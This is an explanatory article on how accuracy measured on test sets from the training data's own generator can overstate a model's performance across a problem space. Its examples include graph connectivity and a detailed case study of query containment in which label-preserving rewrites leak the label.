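# Why high accuracy on a test set built by the same generator can overstate a model's performance on the full problem space

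## Problem spaces, generators and test sets

Many machine-learning models learn from examples that a computer program generates. The program makes up thousands or millions of problems and attaches the correct answer to each. Researchers train a model on most of these examples and test it on the rest. The score fairly measures how well the model does on more output from that program, but the model's performance on the task itself can be very different.

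Graph connectivity is a simple example. A graph is a set of points with lines joining some pairs of them, and two points are connected if a path along the lines leads from one to the other. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers (the kind of neural network behind current language models) to read a graph of 20 points and decide whether each pair is connected. They made the training graphs with the Erdős–Rényi recipe, a standard way to make random graphs, which here joined each of the 190 pairs of points with a probability of 8%. The models were almost perfect on new graphs from the same recipe. But their score fell to nearly zero on two other kinds of graph, one made of two separate chains of ten points and the other of two separate cliques of ten (in a clique, every point is joined to every other).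 Adding layers and searching widely over training settings did not help.

That score counts a graph as correct only if the model gets every pair in it right, so a model can score near zero and still be right about many individual pairs. But the models had met the same standard on nearly all the random graphs, so the scoring method does not explain the drop.

An *instance* is a single question, here a graph together with two of its points. Its *label* is the correct answer, "connected" (positive) or "not connected" (negative). The *problem space* is the set of all instances the task covers, usually up to some size limit. Twenty points allow 2^190 different graphs, about 1.6 × 10^57, with 190 pairs to ask about in each. The size of the space depends on how researchers pose the task. Roy and Saparov (2025), in *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others*, fixed one graph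 with one-way lines and asked their model only about pairs of points in it, so that a graph of 100 points gave 9,900 instances. (Their models learned grid-like graphs well and graphs of many separate chains poorly.)

A *generator* is a procedure that produces instances together with their correct labels. The labels are harder to produce than the instances. Yehuda, Gabel and Schuster (2020) point out in *It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach* that one can easily write a random logical formula without knowing whether any assignment of true and false to its variables satisfies it, and that such a formula is no use for supervised training until someone finds out.

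The Erdős–Rényi recipe can produce every graph on 20 points, including chains and cliques, but some are far more likely than others. When it joins each pair of points with probability 8%, it produces two separate ten-point chains about once in 300 million graphs, and two ten-point cliques less than once in 10^97.

Whether this unevenness matters depends on the *target distribution*, the weighting of instances for which the evaluator wants to know the model's accuracy. An evaluator who will only use the model on sparse random graphs can keep the generator's weighting, but one who wants to know whether the model has learned a correct method might count every instance equally or give awkward ones more weight. A test score is hard to interpret until the evaluator has chosen a target distribution.

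Evaluators can draw on three kinds of test set:

- A *same-generator test set* consists of fresh instances from the procedure that made the training data. Accuracy on it is *in-distribution accuracy*.
- An *exhaustive test set* contains every instance of the problem space up to a stated size, each with its correct label. With five points there are 1,024 graphs and ten pairs in each, so 10,240 instances, which a laptop can label in a moment. With 20 points it is hopeless. Yehuda and colleagues built one with 537,477,120 instances for a problem about database queries.
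- An *independent test set* comes from a procedure that shares no construction steps with the training generator. The chains and cliques of Ye and colleagues are an example.

### Where the labels come from

The most direct method is to draw an instance and have a solver label it. For connectivity, a generator can draw a random graph, pick two points, A and B, and search outward from A, labelling the pair "connected" if the search reaches B. *MathConstraint* (Pati, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for 39 types of combinatorial puzzle. Its program picks a puzzle's parameters, passes an encoded version to an exact solver, and writes the question in English with the solver's result attached. The parameter ranges determine what share of the puzzles are solvable, which was 69.3% in the main set of 329.

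Word problems with slots for numbers work in much the same way, but with a trivial solver. *VeRA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes an example in which Alice has *n* apples and gives *k* to Bob. One piece of code draws *n* and *k* with 0 < *k* < *n* < 100, and another returns the answer, *n* − *k*.

A solver takes negligible time on subtraction or connectivity problems. On harder problems, its running time can grow exponentially with instance size, which is why Yehuda and colleagues call solvers impractical for building the training sets that neural networks need.

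Choosing the answer first and building an instance to fit it takes less computation. To build a "not connected" instance of the connectivity problem, for example, the generator splits the points into two groups, with A in one and B in the other, and draws lines only within each group. The label is correct by construction, so no search is needed. In work on satisfiability (whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true), this is called planting a solution. *Planted-solution SAT and Ising benchmarks from integer factorization* (2026) gives the usual reason for doing this, which is that random formulas come at any size and can be very hard, but have no known solution against which to check a solver's output.

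Building an instance from its answer also lets researchers produce kinds of instances that random sampling rarely yields. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) wanted graphs in which the route from a start to a goal takes many steps. One of their generators first lays down a route of the desired length, then attaches side branches and extra points, and finally shuffles the points' names so that they don't reveal the route.

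A generator can also leave out one of the answers to a yes-or-no question. In *SATURN*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) guarantee that every formula they generate has a solution. This suits their purpose of training language models to find solutions, but a high score on their formulas is no evidence that a model can recognise a formula with none. Their test set contains 160 formulas at the training difficulty and 1,000 at ten harder levels, all of which have solutions.

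The remaining method is to rewrite solved instances in ways that keep the label. If A and B are connected in a graph, the points they name stay connected when a line is added anywhere or the points are renamed consistently. If they are not connected, removing a line also keeps the label. Yehuda and colleagues used rewriting to enlarge a seed set that took a lot of computation to label. A theorem prover labelled each seed, and a chain of random rewrites then turned it into 99 more instances with the same label. Generators often mix these methods, as this one does by using a solver first and then rewriting, which takes little computation.

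Generators appeal to evaluators because they make large test sets cheap to build. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) offers more than 100 generators, each with an automatic checker, and lists their advantages as unlimited instances, adjustable difficulty, no human labelling and no two instances alike. The last advantage holds only where the problem space is large; a generator for five-point connectivity would start repeating instances almost at once. Cheng and colleagues had a language model convert all 1,319 problems of GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic questions, into small generators for about $100 in total, after which each new question takes one run of a program. Because the supply is unlimited, an evaluator with enough time can make the sampling error of a score as small as they like.

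### Accuracy, precision, recall and false positives

*Accuracy* is the share of instances that a model labels correctly. It leaves out a lot of information, which we can see by counting cases. The exhaustive set for five points, with A and B fixed, contains 1,024 graphs. Suppose a crude rule labels them in place of a trained model. The rule adds the number of lines at A to the number at B and answers "connected" if the total is three or more, without ever looking for a route between them.

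| | Rule answers "connected" | Rule answers "not connected" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B are connected | 812 | 62 | 874 |
| A and B are not connected | 28 | 122 | 150 |
| Total | 840 | 184 | 1,024 |

The accuracy is (812 + 122) / 1,024, or 91.2%. *Precision*, the share of positive answers that are correct, is 812 / 840, or 96.7%. *Recall*, the share of positive instances that the rule labels positive, is 812 / 874, or 92.9%. The *false-positive rate*, the share of negative instances that the rule labels positive, is 28 / 150, or 18.7%.

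The *base rate* is a property of the test set, with no model involved: it is the share of positive instances, here 874 / 1,024, or 85.4%. So a program that answers "connected" every time, without reading the graph, already has an accuracy of 85.4%, and the counting rule's 91.2% looks less impressive next to it. Accuracy figures need this kind of floor beside them. In the *MathConstraint* set, always answering "no solution" earns 30.7%, while one of the language models that Pati and colleagues tested, Claude 4.6 Sonnet, managed 18.5% without tools. (A model that answers "solvable" there must also supply a valid solution, which is where many of the points go.)

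On two separate chains of ten points each, the same counting rule gets 92 of the 190 pairs right, an accuracy of 48.4%. Recall is still high, at 88 of the 90 connected pairs, but the false-positive rate rises from 18.7% to 96% because nearly every point on a chain has two lines and the rule treats that as a sign of connection. The rule would score zero under the all-or-nothing scoring of Ye and colleagues.

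### Overfitting and leaked test items

Two better-known faults also make test scores too high. One is *overfitting*, in which a model fits accidental features of its training examples, so it does well on those and worse on others of the same kind. Testing on new items from the same generator is a good and standard way to detect this.

*Leakage*, or contamination, means that test items appear in the training data. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Recent Advances in Large Language Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination*, distinguish exact contamination, where the same item appears in both the training and test data, from syntactic contamination, where the training data contain a version with different wording, spacing or punctuation. Familiarity with published items can raise scores a lot. When Cheng and colleagues changed the numbers and wording of problems from AIME 2024, a hard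 and widely circulated school mathematics competition, the mean accuracy of 16 models fell from 84.46% to 70.25%, and every model did worse. The same changes left scores essentially unchanged on the easy GSM8K questions and on a hard but less circulated set, so the rewriting itself probably did not make the problems harder.

Freshly generated items are a good remedy for this sort of leakage. *Reasoning Core* (2026), a suite of generators for training language models, describes itself as "immune to benchmark contamination" because every instance is new. *BeyondBench* (2025), whose arithmetic tasks alone allow more than 10^15 instances, makes a narrower claim that seems more accurate, which is that its resistance to contamination concerns the memorization of exact instances. New items from the same generator can still be familiar in style. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) compares a model that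 has seen three questions of a certain style with one that has seen 10,000. Neither has seen the next question, but the first model may need actual reasoning to answer it, while the second may get by on something like muscle memory.

Even without overfitting or leakage, a test set from the training generator can hide a model's failures, as search experiments by Saparov and colleagues show. The task was to name the next point on a route from a start to a goal. The researchers drew new training batches from the generator throughout, 883 million examples in total, so the model had no fixed set of items to overfit. They set the first batches aside for testing and deleted any later example that exactly matched a test item, so nothing leaked. One model, trained on plain random graphs, did badly on graphs where it had to look five steps ahead to find the goal, even though its training data included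 a few of them. Such graphs were rare because this generator is exponentially less likely to produce a graph the more steps of lookahead it requires. Most of its graphs need a lookahead of one or two, and in a histogram of ten million of them, the researchers described anything above six as "astronomically unlikely". The failure would therefore barely lower the model's average accuracy on new graphs from the same generator. When the same architecture was trained on graphs built to spread the lookahead evenly, it was close to perfect on every test set they tried, including the plain random graphs, so the network was not too small for the task.

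## What accuracy on generated test data estimates

An average gives each kind of instance only as much influence as its share of the test set, which is how the lookahead failures that Saparov and colleagues found could hide in one. A little notation makes this exact. Let c(x) be 1 if the model labels instance x correctly and 0 if it does not, and let P(x) be the probability that the generator produces x. The in-distribution accuracy is then

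acc(P) = Σ P(x) · c(x),

with the sum running over the whole problem space. An evaluator with a target distribution Q wants a different sum:

acc(Q) = Σ Q(x) · c(x).

Both accuracies use the same model and the same correct answers, and differ only in how they weight the instances. A model that is right on every instance scores 100% under any weighting. So a model that scores 99% under one weighting and 60% under another has not learned a method that works on the whole space.

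A test set of n fresh draws estimates acc(P) with a standard error of √(a(1 − a)/n), where a is acc(P). At an accuracy of 99.8%, 10,000 draws give a 95% interval of about ±0.09 percentage points, and a million draws narrow it to about ±0.009. The standard error doesn't depend on Q, so extra draws don't bring the estimate closer to acc(Q).

*New Report*, a 2026 announcement from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes two things that a benchmark score might estimate. *Benchmark accuracy* is performance on the fixed set of questions in the benchmark, and *generalized accuracy* is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy need a wider error bar because they have to account for chance in which questions were included. For a generated test set, though, the "similar questions" are more output from the same generator, so even generalized accuracy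 is acc(P) unless the evaluator specifies some other population.

### How far apart the two accuracies can be

Let C be the set of instances that the model gets right. Then acc(P) is the probability that P gives to C, and acc(Q) is the probability that Q gives to it. The *total variation distance* between P and Q, written TV(P, Q), is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one set of instances. C is one such set, so

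|acc(P) − acc(Q)| ≤ TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|.

The total variation distance is the share of P's probability that has to move to other instances in the problem space to turn P into Q. Moving probability from an instance the model gets right to one it gets wrong lowers the accuracy by the amount moved, which is the largest drop a move of that size can cause.

Suppose the problem space has two strata, A and B:

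| | Weight under P | Weight under Q | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stratum A | 99.9% | 10% | 99.9% |
| Stratum B | 0.1% | 90% | 0% |

The model's accuracy is 0.999 × 0.999, or 99.8%, under P and 0.1 × 0.999, or 10.0%, under Q. If P and Q differ only in how much weight each stratum gets, the total variation distance is ½(0.899 + 0.899) = 0.899. The accuracy gap is 0.898, almost as large as the bound allows.

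Most models will do better than this worst case. A model with the same 0.2% error rate in both strata would score 99.8% under P and under Q. *On the Theoretical Equivalence of Several Trade-Off Curves Assessing Statistical Proximity* (Siry, Webster and colleagues, 2020) traces the bound to a 2010 paper by Ben-David and colleagues and calls it over-pessimistic because it lets the errors fall anywhere. The 2020 paper tightens the bound by also using the error rate under P. A low error rate under P limits the errors under Q where P and Q share weight, but not where only Q has weight, so in the worst case the model is always wrong there.

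In the example, the model's errors account for 0.2% of P's weight. They raise the error under Q most if they fall in B, which has 0.1% of P's weight but 90% of Q's. The tighter bound is therefore 90.01%, which is exactly the model's error under Q.

Real models can fail in much the same way. Charton and Narayanan (2025), in *Transformers know more than they can tell*, trained small transformers on a calculation with two loops. The first loop starts with an odd number n and replaces it with (3n + 1)/2 until the result is even. The second halves that result until it is odd. For example, 7 becomes 11, 17, 26 and finally 13. The first loop runs k times, where k is the number of 1s at the end of the starting n in binary. Half of all odd numbers have k = 1, a quarter have k = 2, and so on. A model that read and wrote numbers in base 32 scored 99.7% on 100,000 odd numbers drawn evenly up to a trillion.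 It was wrong on every number with k above 9, and these made up 212 of its 265 errors.

Another experiment used a sampler that spreads k evenly from 1 to 16. On numbers from that sampler, the base-32 model could get at most nine in sixteen right, or 56%. A weaker model, working in base 11, is the simplest example of the weighted sum. It was almost always right on two classes of number, which made up a quarter and an eighth of the test set, and almost always wrong on the rest, so its accuracy was 37%.

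For structured instances such as graphs, the total variation distance is often too large for the bound to be informative. An Erdős–Rényi generator that joins each pair of points with 8% probability puts about 15 lines in a 20-point graph, while a graph drawn evenly from all 2^190 possibilities has about 95. The two distributions barely overlap. Their distance is within a billionth of 1, so a model with perfect accuracy on one could have almost any accuracy on the other.

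### Strata that the test set misses

The chance that a test set of n draws contains nothing from a stratum of probability p is (1 − p)^n. If the stratum has a probability of 1 in 100,000, then 10,000 draws miss it about 90% of the time. It takes about 300,000 draws to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one instance, and one instance is little evidence of the model's accuracy on that stratum.

A perfect score has the same limitation. If the true error rate under P is e, the chance of n correct answers in a row is (1 − e)^n, which drops below 5% once e exceeds roughly 3/n. Zero errors in 10,000 draws is therefore evidence that the error rate is below about 0.03%. But a stratum with probability 1 in 100,000 can add at most 0.001% to the error rate, so the model could be wrong on all of it and still be within that bound.

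To get an upper bound on the error under Q, the evaluator has to multiply the upper bound on the error under P by the largest value of Q(x)/P(x), which is 900 in the two-stratum example. Showing that the error under Q is below 1% would then take 270,000 draws from P without a mistake, whereas 300 such draws from Q would be enough.

### Reweighting the test items

An evaluator who knows both P and Q can try to correct the score without collecting new instances. The evaluator weights each test instance by w(x) = Q(x)/P(x) and averages w(x) · c(x) instead of c(x), so instances that the generator overproduces count for less. If P gives some probability to every instance that has nonzero probability under Q, this average converges to acc(Q) as the test set grows.

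The weighted estimate can converge very slowly. In the example, each instance from A gets a weight of about 0.1 and each instance from B a weight of 900. Ten thousand draws contain about ten instances from B, and those ten determine nearly the whole estimate. The usual measure of this problem is the *effective sample size*, (Σw)²/Σw². *ProxPI* (2026), a paper on sampling-based control, interprets it as the number of samples that contribute as if all had equal weight. Here it is about 12. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025), a textbook, gives a more extreme example, where the target is the part of a bell curve more than five standard deviations above the mean. Only about three in ten million draws from the full curve fall there.

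A large effective sample size is not proof that the correction worked, either. A test set of 1,000 draws misses B altogether about 37% of the time. All the weights are then equal, so the effective sample size is a full 1,000. If the evaluator divides by the total weight, as is common, the corrected accuracy comes out at 99.9% when the truth is 10%. (Looking at the average weight would catch this. It should be close to 1, and here it is 0.1.)

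Methods that estimate the weights from data can run into a similar problem. *Reliable Risk Estimation with Kernel Mean Matching under Dependent Sampling* (2026) reports experiments with a method that picks weights to make the test items resemble a sample from the target. In one setting with poor overlap, reweighting cut the mean absolute error from 0.163 to 0.046. As the overlap shrank further, the correction needed weights far above the method's cap. Because the cap ruled out these large weights, the effective sample size stayed fairly high.

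If P gives B no probability, reweighting cannot help. A contributes 0.0999 to acc(Q), but B could contribute anything from 0 to 0.9, so acc(Q) could be anywhere from 10.0% to 99.99%. In practice, reweighting also cannot help when a stratum is extremely rare, as the pairs of ten-point cliques are under the 8% recipe.

Drawing from B directly is much better if someone can write a generator for it. With 1,000 instances from each stratum, the evaluator can multiply the two accuracies by 0.1 and 0.9 and add them to get an estimate with a standard error of at most about 1.4 percentage points.

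### Combining synthetic items with real ones

In some applications the target is a real population, such as a bank's customers, and the evaluator has a few labelled cases from it but not enough for a proper test. Hoang Thanh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Using Synthetic Data to estimate the True Error*, show that synthetic data can help estimate the model's error under certain conditions. They divide the space into regions, each centred on a real labelled case. From the model's error on synthetic items, they subtract the average difference in loss between synthetic and real items in the same region and an allowance for sampling error. They prove that the result is a lower bound on the true error that holds with a chosen probability.

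The theorem requires the number of synthetic items in each region to follow the target's probabilities for the regions. For stable estimates, the researchers also recommend several hundred real labelled cases and a generator that is close to the target. They tested the last condition on simulated data by moving the generator away from the target in steps. As the Kullback–Leibler divergence (another measure of how much two distributions differ) rose from 0 to 0.558, the gap between the bound and the true error grew from 0.015 to 0.037. The correlation between divergence and gap was 0.994.

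Error measured on raw synthetic data could be far from the true error. On a dataset about a bank's marketing calls, a neural network had a true error of 10.5%. When the researchers fitted three kinds of generator to a small dataset, the network's error on raw synthetic items was between 35.5% and 46.5%. Their bounds from the same generators were much closer, between 8.3% and 9.3%. In the main experiments on real datasets, however, they had fitted the generator to the same data that defined the true error.

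Two limits matter for generated test sets more broadly. First, a lower bound on error can show that a model is bad but not that it is good. Second, the target's region probabilities are unknown in practice, so the researchers substitute the generator's, which will be wrong if the generator neglects part of the problem space. They acknowledge that their method can fail when the generator misses rare but important patterns.

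### Which weighting counts as the full problem space

A problem space comes with no weights attached, so "accuracy on the full problem space" has no value until someone chooses Q.

Counting every instance equally can give nearly all the weight to the largest instances, even though it seems neutral. In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) defined a space of logic puzzles called SimpleLogic. Each puzzle lists some facts about Alice ("Alice is happy") and some rules ("if happy and smart, then kind"), then asks whether another statement about her follows. A puzzle uses between 5 and 30 adjectives, called predicates, and up to four times as many rules as predicates. They calculated that over 99.99% of uniformly drawn puzzles have the maximum 30 predicates and 120 rules.

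Large puzzles vastly outnumber small ones. A rule has one to three conditions and one conclusion, so 30 predicates allow 122,670 different rules. Each rule added to an ordered list multiplies the number of possible lists by 122,670. A test set of 10,000 puzzles drawn uniformly from all possible puzzles would probably contain none below the maximum size.

The same thing happens with graphs. Among all graphs of up to 20 points, 99.9998% have exactly 20, and about 99.996% of those are connected. Because of this base rate, a program that always answers "connected" would be almost perfect under uniform weighting. Uniform weighting also depends on what counts as a separate instance. A pair of ten-point cliques has 92,378 distinct labelings, and a pair of ten-point chains has about 3 × 10^17. An evaluator who counts each labeling separately gives the chains trillions of times more weight than the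 cliques, while one who treats relabeled graphs as the same graph gives the two shapes equal weight.

*Stratified* weighting fixes the weight of each stratum in advance. Zhang and colleagues drew the numbers of predicates, facts and rules evenly from their ranges before filling in the puzzle, and collected the same number of puzzles at each reasoning depth from 0 to 6. This ensures that small puzzles appear, but doesn't determine how puzzles are weighted within a stratum. That weighting matters a lot, since models trained on puzzles from one of their two samplers did badly on puzzles from the other.

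The choice between uniform and stratified weighting can reverse the impression a model gives. In *Learning the greatest common divisor*, Charton (2023) trained transformers to find the largest number that divides two given numbers, and tested each model both ways. On pairs drawn uniformly up to a million, a model working in base 10 scored 84.7%. When the answers were spread evenly from 1 to 100, it got 13 of the 100 right. The best model in that set of experiments, which used base 420, scored 96.8% and got 38 right. Uniform pairs raise these models' scores because about 61% of the pairs have the answer 1. They also contain hardly any small numbers, so basic questions like the greatest common divisor of 6 and 9 almost never come up. Still, the stratified test gives an answer of 97 as much weight as an answer of 1, which is hard to justify for any use of the model.

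*Usage-based* weighting bases Q on the instances that people will actually give the model, which makes it the obvious choice for a product. Princeton's *NIST benchmark reliability*, a comment on draft US evaluation guidance, cites a growing number of field reports in which AI agents' results in deployment differ from their benchmark scores. But usage-based weighting needs records of real use, which SimpleLogic lacks because nobody uses it in practice. This weighting can also give almost no weight to a rare case where an error would be very serious.

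*Worst-case* weighting puts all the weight on the stratum where the model does worst. The base-10 divisor model scores about zero under this weighting, because it almost never answers 3 when 3 is correct. A model that scores at least 95% on every stratum will also score at least 95% on any mixture of them, as long as the weighting inside each stratum stays the same. But the lowest of many noisy scores is biased downwards. If a model has a true accuracy of 95% on each of 100 strata and is tested on 100 instances from each, its lowest score will typically be about 89%.

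Worst-case weighting seems to best fit the claim that a model has learned a correct method, because a correct method works on every stratum. Uniform weighting is the hardest of the four to justify, even though it sounds the most like "the full problem space", because it mostly measures accuracy on instances of the largest size. An evaluator who reports accuracy separately for each stratum, such as "99.9% on A, 0% on B", doesn't have to choose weights for everyone, because readers can apply their own.

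## The query-containment experiment: a model tested on every small instance

Yehuda and colleagues built an exhaustive test set of 537,477,120 database-query instances for a study published in July 2020. They trained a neural network on generated examples, and it reached 94.2% accuracy on new examples from the same generator. The network did worse on the exhaustive set, and worse again on a third set of larger instances.

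The network was an LSTM, a design that transformers have since largely replaced, so its scores can't be used to judge what current models can do. Comparing the three test sets is still useful, partly because more than one thing changes from each set to the next.

### When one query contains another

A conjunctive query asks a database for everything that meets all of a list of conditions. Suppose a social network keeps a table called Follows, with a row (a, b) whenever person a follows person b. Here are two queries on it:

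- p(x): Follows(x, y) and Follows(y, x)
- q(x): Follows(x, y)

The first query, p, returns everyone who follows somebody who follows them back, and the second, q, returns everyone who follows anybody. Whatever rows the table has, each person in p's answer is also in q's answer, so q *contains* p. But p does not contain q, because if Ann follows Ben and Ben follows nobody, q returns Ann and p returns no one. An instance of the containment problem is an ordered pair (p, q), and its label is positive if q contains p.

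The definition covers every possible database, but checking one is enough. *How Can We Shrink the Family of Test Databases?* (Sternbach and Cohen, 2026) describes the classical test. It turns the conditions of p into a tiny database by treating each variable as a value, which here gives two rows, (x, y) and (y, x). Then it runs q on that database. If q returns x, as it does here, q contains p. In the other direction, the conditions of q give only the row (x, y). Running p on that row returns nothing, because p also needs (y, x), so p does not contain q.

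Running the second query can take a long time, because it requires finding values for all the variables that satisfy every condition at once. With 24 variables in q and five in p, there are 5^24 combinations, or about 6 × 10^16. Good algorithms skip most of them, but the problem is NP-complete, and every known method takes exponential time on some instances.

A database system can replace a slow query with a faster one if the two are equivalent, meaning that each contains the other. Checking this has become more pressing with language models. Sternbach and Cohen cite an industrial study in which language models proposed more than 3,100 rewrites of real queries, and about a third changed the results. Real queries also include ones that are not conjunctive. Once a database can have missing values, for instance, a single test database no longer settles containment. Even perfect accuracy on conjunctive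 queries would therefore cover only part of what a database system runs.

### From seed pairs to 15 million examples

To build the training data, Yehuda and colleagues first generated random queries, using a procedure described in their supplement. To make a query with m conditions, the generator picks a table for each condition and fills the table's three columns with variables from a pool, allowing repeats. A smaller pool leads to more repeats, which make a query stricter. For example, the condition R(x, x, y) matches only rows whose first two entries are equal.

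They measured strictness as the number of conditions per variable in the pool. If q is much less strict than p, q almost always contains p, and if it is much stricter, it almost never does. They found by experiment that the two answers are about equally common when q's strictness is roughly 2/15 of p's. They called the resulting distribution μ(m1, m2), where p has m1 conditions and q has m2. For example, in μ(10, 8), if p draws on five variables, it has two conditions per variable, so q needs a pool of 30 variables for its strictness to be 2/15 of p's.

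Positive and negative pairs are generated by the same procedure and have the same lengths and strictness, so the researchers expected syntactic features to be "unlikely to help classification".

The automatic theorem prover Vampire labelled these seed pairs. Such labelling can take much longer as instances grow, as Gal, Ascher and Haber (2026) found on the related problem of satisfiability in *Target-Aware Data Augmentation for SAT Prediction*. With a modern solver, making one satisfiable and one unsatisfiable formula took about 2 milliseconds at 50 variables and about 4 seconds at 250. They extrapolated to around 10^8 milliseconds, more than a day, at 500.

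Yehuda and colleagues built the 15 million training samples from only about 150,000 seed pairs by adding 99 rewritten copies of each. The network read each pair as a sequence drawn from 42 symbols, 33 of them variable names and the rest table names, constants and punctuation.

### Accuracy on the three test sets

The same-generator test set had 500,000 pairs from the same rewriting procedure, and the network labelled 94.2% of them correctly, with a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points. The exhaustive set contained every pair in which both queries have two conditions. The third set contained 250,000 pairs from μ(10, 8), without the rewriting. The paper shows the accuracies on the last two sets only in a bar chart, so their order is easier to read than the exact size of each drop.

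Sampling error can't explain the order, because the exhaustive set has none and the standard error with 250,000 independent pairs is at most 0.1 points.

The drop on the exhaustive set is worse than it looks, because a program that always answered "no" would score above 90% there. That program would get fewer than 10% of the pairs wrong, and the network got more than 5.8% wrong, so at best the network made about two fifths fewer errors. On the rewritten pairs, where about half the answers are "yes", it made nearly nine tenths fewer errors than the program would.

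So many pairs are negative partly because small queries often use different tables. If p never mentions a table that q needs, the tiny database built from p has no rows in that table, and q returns nothing. The experiment's vocabulary had two tables, so if each condition is equally likely to use either one, this mismatch alone makes three in eight pairs of two-condition queries negative.

The change in class balance could account for some of the drop. Suppose the network kept the same recall and false-positive rate it had on the rewritten pairs. Since its accuracy on that balanced set was 94.2%, its false-positive rate could be at most 11.6%, which would require 100% recall. In that worst case, it would score a little over 88.4% on a set that is almost all negatives. If it scored lower than that, its error rate must have changed within at least one class.

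### How the rewrites can give away the label

Each rewrite makes a query stricter, makes it looser or leaves its meaning alone. If q already contains p, making p stricter can only remove answers from p, so q still contains it. Making q looser is also safe. If q does not contain p, the safe changes go the other way. The supplement therefore has different rules for the two labels:

| Rewrite | Effect | If q contains p, applies to | If q does not contain p, applies to |
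|---|---|---|---|
| Merge two variables into one | Stricter | p | q |
| Add a condition | Stricter | p | q |
| Split one variable into two | Looser | q | p |
| Delete a condition | Looser | q | Neither |
| Shuffle the conditions | None | Either | Either |

Every rewrite preserves the label, so the training data contain no wrong labels. But because the generator applies the rewrites in chains, small differences between the classes add up. In positive pairs, p gets longer and repeats its variables more, while q gets shorter and repeats its variables less. In negative pairs, q gets longer and more repetitive. Deleting a condition from p would also preserve the label in a negative pair, but the rules don't include it, so negative pairs never get shorter. A network could use these differences to guess the label without comparing the queries' conditions.

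This cue could be enough to predict most of the labels. Suppose p starts out zero to four conditions longer than q, with each difference equally likely for both labels. Every pair then goes through ten rewrites, drawn evenly from those its label allows, and q is long enough not to run out of conditions. A rule that answers "yes" whenever p is at least three conditions longer than q would then be right on about 91% of a balanced set of rewritten pairs.

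On pairs taken directly from μ(10, 8), p is always exactly two conditions longer than the other query, so the rule would always answer "no" and score about 50%. On the exhaustive set, both queries always have two conditions, so the rule would again always answer "no", but it would score above 90% because that is the correct answer for most pairs. If a network had learned only this rule, the problem would show up in its accuracy on the μ(10, 8) pairs but not on the exhaustive set.

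The rewrites also change the seeds' balance of strictness. In the μ(10, 8) example, p has five variables and q has 30. Two merges leave p with three variables, which lowers the ratio of q's strictness to p's from 0.13 to 0.08. Two splits give p seven variables and raise the ratio to 0.19. Merges in p happen only in positive pairs and splits in p only in negative ones, so the rewrites tend to push each pair towards the range of ratios where its label is the usual one. This would make rewritten pairs easier even for a network that compares the queries properly.

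The network may have used some of these cues, but that is an inference from the rules, and the three accuracies can't confirm it. Yehuda and colleagues do conclude that common ways of generating data produce biased datasets, which lead people to overestimate a model's accuracy. They also prove theorems about why fast generators miss part of a hard problem. The leak in these rewrites is a separate problem, and changing the rules could fix it.

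### Query size changed along with the generator

The two harder test sets differ from the training data in query size as well as in how the researchers made them. The exhaustive set has only very small queries. The μ(10, 8) pairs are at the upper edge of the training sizes or beyond it (the paper is inconsistent about the training range). Neural networks often do worse on inputs that are shorter or longer than those they trained on, so a network trained on data with no leak might also have lost accuracy on both sets.

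The reason for a "no" answer can also change with query size. On the assumption above, a missing table rules out containment in three eighths of the two-condition pairs. When p has ten conditions, it lacks one of the two tables in only one of every 512 pairs. A network trained mostly on long queries would have had little chance to learn this reason for a negative label, which is common among short queries.

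To separate the two explanations, someone would have to test both kinds of pair at each size:

| Size of the queries | Rewritten pairs | Pairs without rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Typical training sizes | 94.2% | Not reported |
| Two conditions each | Not reported | Lower (exhaustive set) |
| Ten and eight conditions | Not reported | Lowest (μ(10, 8)) |

The most useful missing result is the one at the top right. An evaluator could draw new pairs from μ at the training sizes and label them with the prover, without rewriting them. If the network scored about 94% on these pairs, size would be the likelier cause of the drops. If it scored far lower, the rewriting would be the cause. The comparison should match the number of conditions in each query and the share of positive pairs, but not the final number of variables or the difference in length between p and q within each label, because those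 are part of what the rewriting changes.

This test still wouldn't show whether the network had relied on a leaked cue or the rewritten pairs were just easier. It could help to train a second network on the same seeds, using only rewrites that both labels allow, such as shuffling the conditions or renaming the variables consistently. If the second network did much better than the first on new pairs from μ, the first would have learned something from the one-sided rewrites that doesn't carry over to those pairs.

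A neural network can stay accurate when the size of the instances changes. *Solving the Tree Containment Problem Using Graph Neural Networks* (2024) concerns whether a branching network of evolutionary history contains a given family tree. A model trained on instances with up to 20 leaves kept a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on positives and negatives) above 0.9 on test sets with up to 100 leaves, though accuracy fell as the difference in size grew. This is weak evidence about the LSTM, because both the problem and the type of neural network are different.

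Without the control, the cause of the drops is uncertain, but 94.2% was still too high an estimate of the network's accuracy on all two-condition pairs and on pairs from μ(10, 8). The cause does affect what to do next. Training on a wider range of sizes could help with sizes the network never saw, but it would not remove a leak in the rewrites; fixing that would require better rewrites.

### Labels from outside the training generator

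Researchers still label training data by construction, but they can take the test labels from elsewhere. Gal and colleagues built the satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas in their data differently. To make a satisfiable formula, their program plants a solution. To make an unsatisfiable one with three variables per clause, it picks three variables, includes all eight clauses that can be made from them, which together form a contradiction, and then adds other clauses. A network could label all such data correctly by looking for the eight clauses.

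They tested their networks on an existing benchmark whose labels come from a solver. The benchmark's random formulas hardly ever contain all eight clauses on the same three variables, so looking for them would not help. On the benchmark's easy formulas, one network's accuracy started near random guessing and improved as the training set grew to 10,000 formulas. However, the researchers had matched some statistics of their training formulas to those of the benchmark, so the result may not extend to other kinds of formulas.

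For database queries, researchers can now sometimes check each answer instead of relying on an average. *SeQLean* (2026) first uses a fixed procedure to try to determine whether two queries are equivalent. If that fails, it asks a language model for a verdict and a proof or counterexample, and accepts the verdict only if the proof checker Lean verifies it. The system resolved 112 (28%) of 397 query pairs from the Calcite collection, two of them with the language model. Those 112 answers are verified, so they are correct however the pairs were chosen. A program that always answered "equivalent" would be right on 393 of the 397 pairs, but nobody could tell from its answers which four were wrong.

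## Why a fast generator of labelled instances leaves out part of a hard problem

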